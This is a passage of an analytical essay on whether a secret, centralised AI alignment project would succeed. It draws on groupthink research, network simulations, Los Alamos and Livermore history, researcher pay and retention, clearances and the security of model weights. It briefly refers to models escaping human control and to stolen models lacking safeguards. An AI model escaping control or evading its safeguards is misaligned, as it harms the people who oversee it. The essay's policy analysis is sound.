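Secrecy also leaves the project with less outside research to read. Suppose that each published result leads outsiders to an average of *r* further results, each of which leads to *r* more. One publication then produces 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*), results in total, as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, publishing doubles the output, and the project can read the extra results. If *r* is 0.1, publishing adds only about 11%. These values are invented, but the real *r* would depend on how many capable people remain outside the project, and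 so would the amount of research lost to secrecy. A project that had hired nearly all of them would lose little by not publishing. It would also find little outside work worth reading, so one-way isolation would be hardly better for it than two-way.

The most serious problem with secrecy is that it would keep the results from people who need them. Unless the project builds all the most advanced AI itself, its methods will reduce the danger only if other developers use them. It could share them with a limited group of companies under security rules, and the wartime contractors' record gives some reason to think this could work. But each added company would make theft or a leak more likely, and developers in rival countries would probably still be excluded.

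The project could instead publish after a delay. For the inventions that Gross studied, a wartime delay of about two and a half years did not permanently stop follow-on work. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to gain only an extra year or two for safety research. If he is right about how little time there is, a project that waited as long as that would publish its methods after developers needed them.

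## Does a closed group settle on the wrong ideas?

A group that loses touch with outsiders loses the people most likely to point out its mistakes. Critics of closed projects usually call this danger groupthink, but the research on groupthink is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. Models and experiments on how people who share results come to agree provide better evidence.

### Janis and groupthink

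The writer William Whyte used the word "groupthink" in 1952 to attack conformity in American business, and the psychologist Irving Janis later named a theory after it, as Montgomery College's *Groupthink* recounts. Janis used the word to describe how people in a close-knit group think when they want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which President Kennedy's advisers approved a plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles against Fidel Castro's much larger forces. Some advisers had serious doubts but said little in the meetings.

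The theory starts with conditions such as a cohesive group, insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, members with similar backgrounds, and stress. These produce eight symptoms, including self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and a false impression that everyone agrees. The symptoms lead to bad decisions, in which the group considers few options and makes no backup plan. An isolated crash programme would meet several of the starting conditions by design, so if the theory were well supported, there would be strong reason to expect the programme to make bad decisions.

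Janis worked mainly from government disasters whose outcomes he already knew. Anyone who looks for signs of excessive agreement behind a known disaster will probably find some, and successful groups may show the same signs. Aldag and Fuller object in *Beyond Fiasco* that the theory mostly addresses major fiascos and that nobody had revised it to fit later findings. Janis's own test was demanding because it required practically all the symptoms to appear, along with the conditions and the consequences. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, finds no empirical support for the idea that cohesive groups produce all of these characteristics together.

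*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) counts 24 variables in the theory. Researchers had adequately tested only a few of them, with mixed results. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) is more favorable, crediting the theory with prompting research, but it also describes the body of evidence as small. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* contains the full range of opinions on the theory, all based on the same evidence.

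The part of groupthink theory that has held up best concerns how leaders run discussions. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Matie Flowers had some team leaders announce their preferred solution at the start and others invite ideas first. Teams whose leaders invited ideas first proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. How well the members knew one another made little difference. This suggests worrying more about how a project's director runs meetings than about whether its isolated staff become close friends. An open project can have the same problem, as the Human Brain Project did when its small executive committee overrode much of its own field.

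### When everyone hears the news at once

Groups can also settle on a wrong idea without any social pressure, when every member is honest and reasonable. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, showed this with a computer simulation in which scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. The simulation works like this:

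1. Each scientist starts with a random opinion about whether the new method is better.
2. Each then tries whichever method they currently think is better.
3. Each looks at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and updates their opinion using the standard rules of probability.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has dropped the new method or become almost certain that it is better.

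Step 2 causes the problem, because a scientist who drops the new method stops producing evidence about it. If everyone drops it, nobody will discover the mistake, since further trials of the old method provide no evidence about the new one.

Suppose the new method has an unlucky run early on. If all the scientists are in touch, the bad results reach everyone in the same round and can lead them all to abandon the method. If the scientists form a ring, and each hears only from two neighbours, the news takes many rounds to spread. Meanwhile, someone who hasn't heard it keeps testing the new method and may get results good enough to bring the others back to it. Zollman found that the ring settled on the better method more often than the fully connected group, but took longer.

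In later work Zollman used stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living there. Most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and eventually won a Nobel Prize. Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly, so his large, widely read study probably delayed the right answer by decades.

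Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, each runs few trials, and the two methods are almost equally good. With more data or a clearer difference between the methods, the fully connected group gets the right answer about as often, and sooner.

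David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied a different kind of problem in 2007. Their simulated workers looked for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, where the value of one choice depended on several others. In such a problem, a worker who changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements will usually get stuck on a solution that no single change can improve, even though better combinations exist. In each round, a worker copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own. Otherwise, it changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped.

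When every worker could see every other, they all quickly copied the best early solution and improved it until no single change could make it better. By then they had no other solutions to draw on. When workers could see only their neighbors in a long line, a good solution spread slowly, and workers further along had time to find others that could be improved more. The fully connected group did better in the short run but worse in the long run.

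### People are not simulated workers

These results depend on rules the programmer chose for how people copy. Mason and Watts tested real people in *Collaborative learning in networks*, a series of 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Participants played a game in which they drilled for oil on a map. In each of 15 rounds, a player picked a spot, learned how much oil it gave, and saw the spots and yields of three other players. One area of the map was much richer than the rest but hard to find. Mason and Watts varied who could see whom, so that a discovery could reach everyone in a few steps in some groups but needed many more in others.

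Groups in which news travelled fast did better at this game than slow ones, contrary to what Lazer and Friedman's result would predict if it carried over to people. Mason and Watts had chosen a problem with the features that should favour slow networks, and they attribute the fast groups' success to the players' own decisions about when to copy and when to explore. Lazer and Friedman's workers always copied a better neighbour, but people sometimes keep looking anyway. Every player had three contacts, so the experiments do not compare a sparse network with one in which everybody sees everybody, and that much contact could still do harm.

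A later set of 16 contests had the opposite result, with the groups that communicated more slowly winning every time. Participants tried to improve statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it scored better than their own, much as Lazer and Friedman's workers had.

So the copying rule probably matters more than the speed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* describes a study that reached this conclusion. Well-connected groups did better when members adopted the solution most of their contacts favoured, and less connected groups did better when members copied the best performer. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds that people can also combine their perspectives to reach solutions none of them would have found alone. In its model, groups that only copy often do worse than people working separately, while groups that mainly collaborate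 do best when highly connected.

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave 16-person groups a puzzle to solve from scattered clues and varied how tightly the members' contacts were clustered. Tightly clustered groups found a wider range of information but proposed a narrower range of theories about it. If this holds for research, a single site would be better at collecting experimental results about AI models than at thinking of new explanations. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, likewise found that teams that interacted more were better at refining their work but worse at innovating, though the effects were modest.

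All these tasks have a score that players can see, and most take under an hour, so the results don't show how many meetings a research director should hold. They do support the worry that everybody will drop their own idea for whichever one currently looks best.

### Separate teams and a sealed team

Zollman's model limits communication between people working on the same problem, so his result doesn't support isolating the whole group from outsiders. Sixty researchers could form six teams of ten in different cities that compare results twice a year, or they could all work at one closed site, talk every day, and hear little from anyone else. Both arrangements limit communication, but only the first gives an unpopular idea somewhere to survive. The second is close to Zollman's fully connected group, with the added disadvantage that no outsider can reopen a question the group has closed.

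Los Alamos was also a single fenced site, but it had implosion as a backup, and measurements soon revealed the flaw in the plutonium gun design. A project whose mistakes take years to show would have less protection against wrong ideas.

Compartmentalisation doesn't fix this either. It normally gives each team a different piece of one plan, so the project still makes only one attempt at each piece. To keep variety, managers would have to give several teams the same problem.

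An isolated project could still add to the variety of ideas in the world if a large open field continued alongside it, although Iaria and colleagues found no such gain when the First World War divided scientists into two camps. Even then, outsiders could not object to the project's arguments without seeing them.

### Five approaches that share an assumption

Funding several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did, protects a project much less if the methods share a hidden flaw.

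Suppose a project funds five approaches, and each has a 15% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%.

Now suppose all five rest on one assumption, for instance that researchers will be able to read a model's intentions from its internal workings. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach independently has a 30% chance of working. If it is false, they all fail. Each approach alone still has a 15% chance (half of 30%), so a reviewer who assessed them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or 42%.

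Adding more approaches of the same kind makes the gap wider:

| Number of approaches | Independent | All resting on one assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 42% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% |
| 20 | 96% | 50% |

More funding cannot raise the figures in the right-hand column above 50%, because the assumption is false half the time, and when it is false everything built on it fails.

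Adding a dissenting approach can help a project more than adding another that shares its assumption. If the project with a 42% chance of success adds a sixth approach that shares the assumption, its chance rises to 44%. If it adds one that has the same 15% chance but doesn't share the assumption, its chance rises to 50%. Even a dissenting approach with only a 5% chance raises the project's chance slightly more than a sixth conforming one with 15%, because it can succeed when all the others fail, but a director who ranks proposals by how promising each looks would reject it.

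The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. But a closed project makes shared assumptions more likely, because one leadership chooses the staff, who then learn mainly from each other. Alignment research has schools that disagree about basic assumptions, and a director from one school could easily fill the whole site with people who share its assumptions.

### Livermore, the official rival

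The American government has deliberately created disagreement inside a secret programme at least once. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued for a second weapons laboratory, partly because Teller thought Los Alamos was not doing enough on the hydrogen bomb. The government's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the idea because it would divide scarce talent. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

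The historian Peter Galison thinks the underlying reason was mistrust created by secrecy, according to the American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics*. The official purpose was competition, and Livermore's job was to work on designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes reducing groupthink and blind spots as part of the reason for this competition.

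The laboratory tested its first few designs in 1953 and 1954, and they failed. By 1955 its designs were succeeding and meeting the military's requirements. A manager judging the laboratory on its first two years might well have closed it, so the variety depended on a sponsor who would tolerate embarrassing failures.

During the Cold War, the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions. The National Academies committee credits these with much smaller and lighter hydrogen bombs, which could fit on submarine missiles, and with safer explosives. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) cites a researcher who wrote her doctorate on the competition as saying that the rivalry played an essential part in the development of intercontinental missiles.

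Some of the praise for competition between the laboratories goes too far. Washington Monthly reports historians' view that the rancour was probably worth it because competition produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. But Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, about two months after Livermore opened, so the new laboratory can hardly have sped it up, though the fear of getting a rival may have. The later improvements also had other causes, such as generous budgets and more than a thousand nuclear tests by 1992, and there is no comparison case in which America had only one laboratory.

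The clearest case of a rival correcting an error is the X-ray laser, which was supposed to use a nuclear explosion to power beams that could destroy missiles. Livermore developed it and ran early tests in the 1980s, while Teller promoted it to the White House. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, tried to correct Teller's optimistic claims in letters to Washington, but the laboratory's director would not send them. Los Alamos, which did not need that director's permission, later showed that the concept was infeasible.

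Both laboratories served the same government and wanted to build weapons, so neither had much reason to ask whether the country needed smaller bombs. A second team protects a project only against assumptions that the two teams don't share.

### Secret journals and conferences

Most secret researchers had no rival laboratory like Livermore, but they did have ways to criticise each other. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a "classified community" in the American national laboratories, made up of secret conferences, secret publications and committees with overlapping members. Scientists accepted the secrecy restrictions for practical and patriotic reasons, and recreated some of the normal practices of science within them.

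The Atomic Energy Commission's researchers edited a classified journal, *Nuclear Science and Technology* (1955), with a circulation of over 1,000 and an estimated 5,000 readers. The editors invited arguments for and against controversial issues, letters criticising earlier articles, and half-developed ideas. They excluded papers on weapons and anything that would reveal production rates, so the most secret subjects got no debate there. The editors also complained that readers were sending in too few new ideas for reactors.

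The *Journal of Defense Research*, which the Pentagon's research agency started in 1969, had proper refereeing. The Defense Science Board (1985), a panel of technical advisers to the Pentagon, found that reviewers rejected 32% of papers, accepted 20% as they were and 48% with changes. About 1,200 copies circulated, mostly to contractors.

That review took place because a Pentagon board had recommended closing the journal. The board thought readers worked in single disciplines and did not need to see so much secret material from other fields. The advisers replied that the people working on lasers are physicists and engineers who happen to work on them, and that they need to know about other areas. The advisers also knew of no security violation involving the journal. The Pentagon kept it. However, the advisers had met only once, and many of them were probably sympathetic because they already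 knew the journal as defence researchers.

In 2013 the intelligence agencies had to start another secret journal, this time for cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* quotes their explanation that researchers in the field had no widely recognised secure place to publish. It also notes that researchers who work in secret by definition cannot take full advantage of normal peer review.

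A secret journal needs a large secret community to supply independent referees. American defence research cost about $40 billion a year in 1985, and a referee could work for a different company or service from the author. In an alignment project with a few hundred staff, the referee would probably be a colleague with the same boss. As a partial remedy, the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005) proposes that secret researchers also compete and publish in open science, so that outsiders can examine their basic ideas before the researchers apply them in secret. But this isn't always easy. Scientists quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, described academics who refused to send drafts of their papers to anyone doing classified research.

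### Checking weapons without testing them

Until 1992, Los Alamos and Livermore settled most of their arguments by nuclear testing. The United States then stopped testing, and the laboratories had to use computer models and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether ageing bombs would still work. Alignment researchers could face a similar difficulty, because they can't safely run the final test.

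The laboratories responded by checking each other much more. The National Academies committee estimates that each of the three weapons laboratories (the third, Sandia, makes the non-nuclear parts) takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of which involve only the laboratory's own people. Since 2008, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore have also been able to ask a team at the other laboratory to assess their weapons independently. That team uses its own computer programs and physics models. If the two teams get similar answers by different methods, both trust the result more, and if they disagree, they look for the reason.

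The National Academies committee concluded that reviewers from the same laboratory may be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses, and it gave examples of outsiders who helped. Staff at Sandia missed a mathematical error in a safety system despite several internal reviews, and a British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems noticed it. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

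The committee judged peer review at the laboratories healthy overall. It found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, which it attributed partly to the designers' skill and partly to people finding many of their own mistakes while preparing for review. It also looked for problems that reviews had missed and found no clear examples. That is only mildly reassuring, because without nuclear tests a shared mistake about how a bomb explodes could stay hidden for decades.

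Competition fared worse, with no full design competition since 1992. In a later design study for a replacement warhead, the two teams criticised each other's designs at a large meeting, in front of the officials who would choose between them. This improved both designs but caused resentment that remained in 2015, and Congress cancelled the warhead before anyone had built a prototype. The assessments that began in 2008 avoid such resentment because the results go privately to the director who asked for them and no funding depends on them. The National Academies committee recommended that rival designers get a chance to answer technical criticism before they present their work to officials.

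It also reported a concern that the two design laboratories were becoming too alike. Staff and managers increasingly moved between them, and the government encouraged the laboratories to cooperate and share computer programs. Each step saves money and looks sensible by itself, but laboratories that use the same program will make the same mistakes. The committee wanted the laboratories to keep independent design teams with different methods, even though this would cost more.

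## Would the right people come, and would they stay?

Several independent teams need more good people than one team does, and experienced alignment researchers are scarce. A central project would have to hire many of them from companies that pay extremely well and already let them work on alignment.

### What would attract them

A company-sized computing budget would attract university researchers by letting them work on frontier models. Company researchers already have the computing power, but the project would free them from having to work around product releases. Some people would also come for the mission. The more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed the slowdown statement in 2026 are obvious candidates, though signing a statement is much easier than moving to a remote site.

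Good colleagues are another attraction, and having them close by should help the work. The effect of proximity is hard to measure because people who want to work together tend to choose offices near each other. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided this problem by studying the Jussieu campus in Paris after France banned asbestos in public buildings. From 1997, an outside agency moved the laboratories in five waves to clear the buildings. Laboratories often moved at short notice with little say in where they went, so many ended up with neighbours they hadn't chosen.

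Catalini used about 39,500 papers to compare each pair of laboratories before and after the moves. Pairs that came to share a building became 3.5 times as likely to write a paper together, and their joint papers were more likely to be among the most cited. The effect came mostly from pairs that worked on dissimilar subjects and would otherwise have been less likely to meet. But collaboration remained rare. The average pair had only a 0.4% chance of publishing together in a given year.

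This supports bringing people together, but not keeping them there. The 248 pairs that the moves separated did not collaborate significantly less afterwards, so people who already know each other can apparently keep collaborating at a distance. A project might get much of the benefit by hosting researchers for a year and then letting them go home. Catalini also cites an experiment in which scientists randomly assigned to the same room for 90 minutes became 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

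Short distances also mattered. Laboratories at Jussieu were only about 170 metres apart on average, yet sharing a building still made a large difference. A fenced town with dozens of buildings could lose much of the advantage of proximity.

Laboratories that shared a building also became more alike in their topics and the papers they cited, even when Catalini excluded their joint work. This is a drawback for a project that already gets too little outside criticism.

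### The price of not publishing

Many scientists want to publish, and a secret project would have to pay them not to. Salary comparisons can hide this, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong candidate has offers of $100,000 from a firm that lets her publish and $125,000 from one that doesn't, while a weaker candidate has offers of $64,000 and $80,000. If she takes the job that allows publishing and he takes the one that doesn't, freedom will seem to come with higher pay, even though she gave up 20% to publish and he gained 25% by agreeing not to.

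Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by asking postdoctoral biologists about all their job offers, including those they turned down, and comparing the offers each person received. Offers with more freedom to do and publish science paid roughly 20 to 25% less. The pattern held when Stern left out university jobs, but it depended critically on this within-person comparison. The sample was small, limited to one field, and is now more than 20 years old.

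Later work shows that scientists differ widely around that average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much pay they would need to take industrial jobs that did or didn't let them publish. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, and a few saw publishing as a burden. An employer could therefore keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who don't mind. But abler scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, because they cared more about it. A project that hired the people who asked for the least extra pay would tend to get weaker researchers.

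How much compensation people want for not publishing also depends on why they want to publish. In *The Price of Silence*, people who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less than people who wanted to advance science. Money can make up for a thinner CV, but it doesn't share results with other researchers.

Alignment researchers may differ from biologists here, because some of them think publishing speeds up dangerous AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept working for years after it stopped publishing most of its new research. Secrecy could attract people with this view. That would make hiring easier but also fill the project with people who already agree about the danger.

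### A rough bill

Stern's estimate suggests roughly how much more a project would have to pay researchers to work in secret. If open work pays 20 to 25% less than closed work, then closed work pays 25 to 33% more than open work (1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.75 = 1.33).

This is a percentage of the companies' pay, which is very high. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, including staff who do no research. Meta offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Safety jobs pay less than that, but still a lot. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would oversee its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. A plausible figure for a senior researcher is $2 million a year, and the table shows the results for 300 researchers if that figure is too high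 or too low.

| Pay per person | 300 people, open project | Extra for secrecy | 300 people, secret project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $300 million | $75–100 million | $375–400 million |
| $2 million | $600 million | $150–200 million | $750–800 million |
| $5 million | $1,500 million | $375–500 million | $1,875–2,000 million |

The table probably overstates the extra pay needed for people who already work at frontier companies. They accept a good deal of secrecy now, so their current pay should include some of the premium for it. But the table includes nothing for isolation. Staff at a remote site would want compensation for living there, and some would refuse at any salary because their partners could not work nearby.

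A rich government could afford any of these bills, and the middle one is small compared with the cost of the computing power the project would need. The harder problem is that governments have rules against paying such salaries. The top of the main American civil service pay scale was just under $200,000 in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and does some alignment research, has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000.

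Low pay has not stopped the British institute from hiring. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone who moved there from a $2 million job took a pay cut of about 90%, far more than the discount Stern found. So a government can recruit some very good people on mission alone. But the institute is in central London and publishes much of its research, so we can't infer from its hiring how many people would accept the same pay for secret work at an isolated site.

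Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, worry that a public AI project in Europe could easily lose the competition for talent. They suggest starting with a few prominent researchers who will attract others, as the British institute did with Geoffrey Irving and its American counterpart did with Paul Christiano. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the project dependent on political support, and researchers thinking of leaving a company for a government project will remember what happened to the American institute. In February 2025, less than a year after Christiano's appointment was announced, its director left and the press reported plans for deep staff cuts at its parent agency. In June the government renamed the institute, dropping "safety" from its name.

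The government can get around the salary rules by paying a contractor to run the laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army and employed its civilian scientists.

### Bringing in people from other fields

A project could avoid competing for the few existing alignment researchers by recruiting from neighbouring subjects. Kyle Myers, an economist, has measured how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. America's National Institutes of Health usually lets medical researchers propose their own subjects, but it sometimes sets aside money for a subject it chooses and calls for applications. Myers compared the subjects of these calls with the earlier work of the scientists who did and didn't apply.

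Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces the abstract of an early draft of Myers's paper, reports that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes a shift of that size as qualitatively small. This is grant money, which pays for equipment and assistants as well as salaries, so it can't simply be added to the costs above. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that the size of the grant mattered much less than how close the topic was to a scientist's previous work. A topic in the closest 1% had about 100 times the effect on applications that a topic at the 80th percentile had.

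The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), is more encouraging for funders. Switching costs are still large, but the scientists who pursue these targeted grants appear to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra expense.

If AI researchers behave similarly, most recruits will come from work already close to alignment. People who train frontier models are probably the best source, because they know the systems well and hiring them would take some effort away from making AI more capable. Cryptographers and mathematicians would be harder to recruit, but the project would need some of them if it wanted approaches that don't share the field's usual assumptions.

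Hiring people who already do alignment research adds much less than hiring people new to it. If a project took on 300 researchers and 200 of them had been doing similar work at AI companies, the world would have only 100 more people on the problem. The companies would also lose 200 people who had been checking their frontier models.

Los Alamos got physicists to switch fields quickly, and many of them learned about explosives and shock waves from scratch. But a war was on, most universities had already given up normal research, and the physicists expected to go home afterwards.

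### What happened when the war ended

Staff began leaving Los Alamos before the summer of 1945 was over. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes a "mass exodus" that nearly finished the laboratory. Universities were rebuilding their departments and offered large salaries. Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi returned to academic jobs, and younger staff left for graduate school, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*. Weapons work languished until the summer of 1946. Many of the technicians were soldiers whom the Army had drafted out of college, and the laboratory lost a large part of its technical staff when they left, according to Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues*.

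Carson Mark, who later ran the laboratory's theoretical division, recalled in Los Alamos Science that many important people could hardly wait to get back to the places where they felt they still belonged. They had come to Los Alamos only for the war and had never really moved there.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British mission, left even earlier. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he resigned when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme. The sense of a shared task kept nearly everyone else there while the war lasted, even after the project's original justification had gone.

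An alignment project would have no event like Japan's surrender to mark its end. If it set a deadline of two or three years, it could ask people to put their ordinary lives on hold, as Los Alamos did. Without a deadline, it would be asking them to make a career there, and they would want what people usually want from a career, including a reputation outside the project and some prospect of another job. Secret work makes both harder to get. Americans given access to classified information sign a secrecy agreement that never expires, and may have to submit later writing to the government for review.

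Los Alamos did eventually get people to stay. Norris Bradbury reluctantly agreed to direct it for six months, and Los Alamos National Laboratory records that he stayed for 25 years. He persuaded a core of scientists to remain, and Congress settled the laboratory's legal position with a law that took effect in January 1947. The town kept its gates until 1957. A closed site can therefore keep good people for decades, but Los Alamos first lost most of its famous scientists and took more than a year to become a place where people planned to stay.

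### Leaving when there is nowhere else to go

AI companies lose people too. SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits through their second year and OpenAI 67%. If those rates continued, Anthropic would keep about half of its recruits for six years (0.8³ is 0.51) and OpenAI about 30% (0.67³). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably attracted some of them, but the company was also growing very fast, and a stake in it looked like a good investment.

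These figures cover more than safety staff. The evidence on safety staff in particular is mainly individual cases. OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up in 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI research on how its models respond to distressed users, followed him there in January 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and left the industry. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers.

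Several of these people disagreed with their employer and could continue the same work elsewhere. A central project that held most of the money and computing power would take that option away. Unhappy researchers would have to stay or give up the subject, so turnover might be low even if many of them were unhappy. Managers would then lose one of the clearest signs that something was wrong.

### Who would be allowed in

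If the work were classified, the project could not hire everyone who wanted to come. American rules normally restrict access to citizens. An agency can make an exception for a foreigner with rare skills, but only for limited material. Investigators also look at an applicant's foreign relatives and financial interests, which makes the process slower and less certain for immigrants who have become citizens.

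A citizens-only rule would exclude a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where people studied is only a rough guide to their citizenship, but if even half of the 63% who took their first degree abroad were still foreign citizens, the rule would exclude nearly a third of the candidates.

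Clearance also takes time, around eight months for the average American top-secret clearance in 2024 and 2025. If safety research gains only the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, a recruit could spend a third or more of that time waiting. The project could give people unclassified work in the meantime. Reddel and Pataki propose security in tiers, with a more open level for research that doesn't need protection, which would also make room for good people who could never get a clearance.

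The Manhattan Project was more flexible about whom it hired than its reputation suggests. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he produced the first chain reaction in 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war. Security officers objected to Oppenheimer because of his communist friends and relatives, and Groves ordered them to clear him anyway. A modern project that followed the normal rules would have excluded both men.

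This difficulty would be greater for an international project, because every member would have to trust the others' vetting. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades and could probably manage it. Other likely members have much less practice. Japan, for example, had no clearance system for people in private companies who handle sensitive economic and technical information until May 2025. Partners can also change the terms later. British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear work.

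### The case that an international sponsor would recruit better

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks an international project could have an advantage in hiring over one run by the United States alone. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he proposes that the United States and eight allies jointly sponsor a project to build AGI, a much larger task than alignment research. If the United States alone would control the AGI, foreign researchers might grow nervous about helping to build it, and their governments could even threaten to ban them from working on American projects, but a shared project would remove that worry.

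MacAskill also expects that involving several governments would help recruit Americans. Some of the best researchers might refuse to work for their own government, especially under a president whom AI researchers disliked, but join a project in which several governments watched one another. They might also accept burdensome security rules more willingly. This is plausible, because researchers who agree to work in secret have to trust whoever will use the results, and several governments that can each object are easier to trust than one.

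Little direct evidence supports it, though. CERN attracts physicists from all over the world, but it publishes its results and lets them leave with their reputations intact, so it is a poor test of recruitment to a secret project. MacAskill's plan would also give the United States 52% of the votes. That might not reassure a researcher who mainly fears American control, although major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. MacAskill himself only tentatively favours the plan and has become more hesitant since first writing it.

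His argument is stronger for a project that does most of its alignment work in the open. Such a project could hire the foreign researchers whom international sponsorship is supposed to attract, including the many from China, which would not be a founding member. It would have to turn away more of those people as it classified more of the work.

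## Would isolation keep the work secure?

A project should limit whom it hires and what its staff publish only if the limits protect something. An alignment project would hold three kinds of information, and the case for secrecy is different for each: the weights of frontier models, ideas that make AI more capable, and findings about how to make AI safe.

### What needs protecting

Weights need the most protection. A thief with enough computing power can copy them and run the model immediately, without repeating the research or training. Bengio and colleagues add that stolen models might lack the original safeguards, and that thieves don't face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. Outside researchers could learn a lot from the weights, but the project could invite them in to study the model instead of releasing the weights. The project can also keep the weights on a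 few servers, which makes them fairly easy to keep track of.

Ideas are harder to guard. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a chat at a party. Ideas also lose value with time. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. If a project's secret methods cut that need to a quarter, outsiders improving at the same pace would catch up in about 16 months without stealing anything.

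Most safety findings are more useful when published, because they reduce danger only when other developers use them and because outsiders can find mistakes in them. Theft of these findings also does less harm, because a rival that used a stolen method for keeping models under human control would have models that were less likely to escape. The theft would still do some harm, since those models would also be more obedient tools for whatever the rival wanted to do.

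Some safety findings do help developers race ahead, as training on human ratings did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had stolen that method before its publication could have made every later model they trained better behaved and much more useful. A project would have to judge such findings one at a time. It would probably keep too many secret, because security officers get the blame for leaks and hardly anyone notices when a useful paper goes unpublished.

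### The spies at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was among the most heavily guarded places of its time, yet at least four Soviet spies worked inside. Los Alamos National Laboratory identifies them as Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British mission; Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist; David Greenglass, an Army machinist; and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician. The laboratory considers Fuchs by far the most damaging.

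The fence did little to stop them, because they worked inside it. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb in nearby Santa Fe. Guards might have found the papers if they had searched him at the gate, but he also knew the design.

Free discussion inside the laboratory made Fuchs more valuable as a spy. He worked on implosion and understood how the whole bomb worked, while Greenglass saw only some of the parts and supplied rough sketches. Compartmentalisation would have limited what Fuchs could give away, but it would probably also have slowed the work on implosion. An alignment project would face the same choice, because open discussion makes a closed site productive but also lets one disloyal member take nearly everything.

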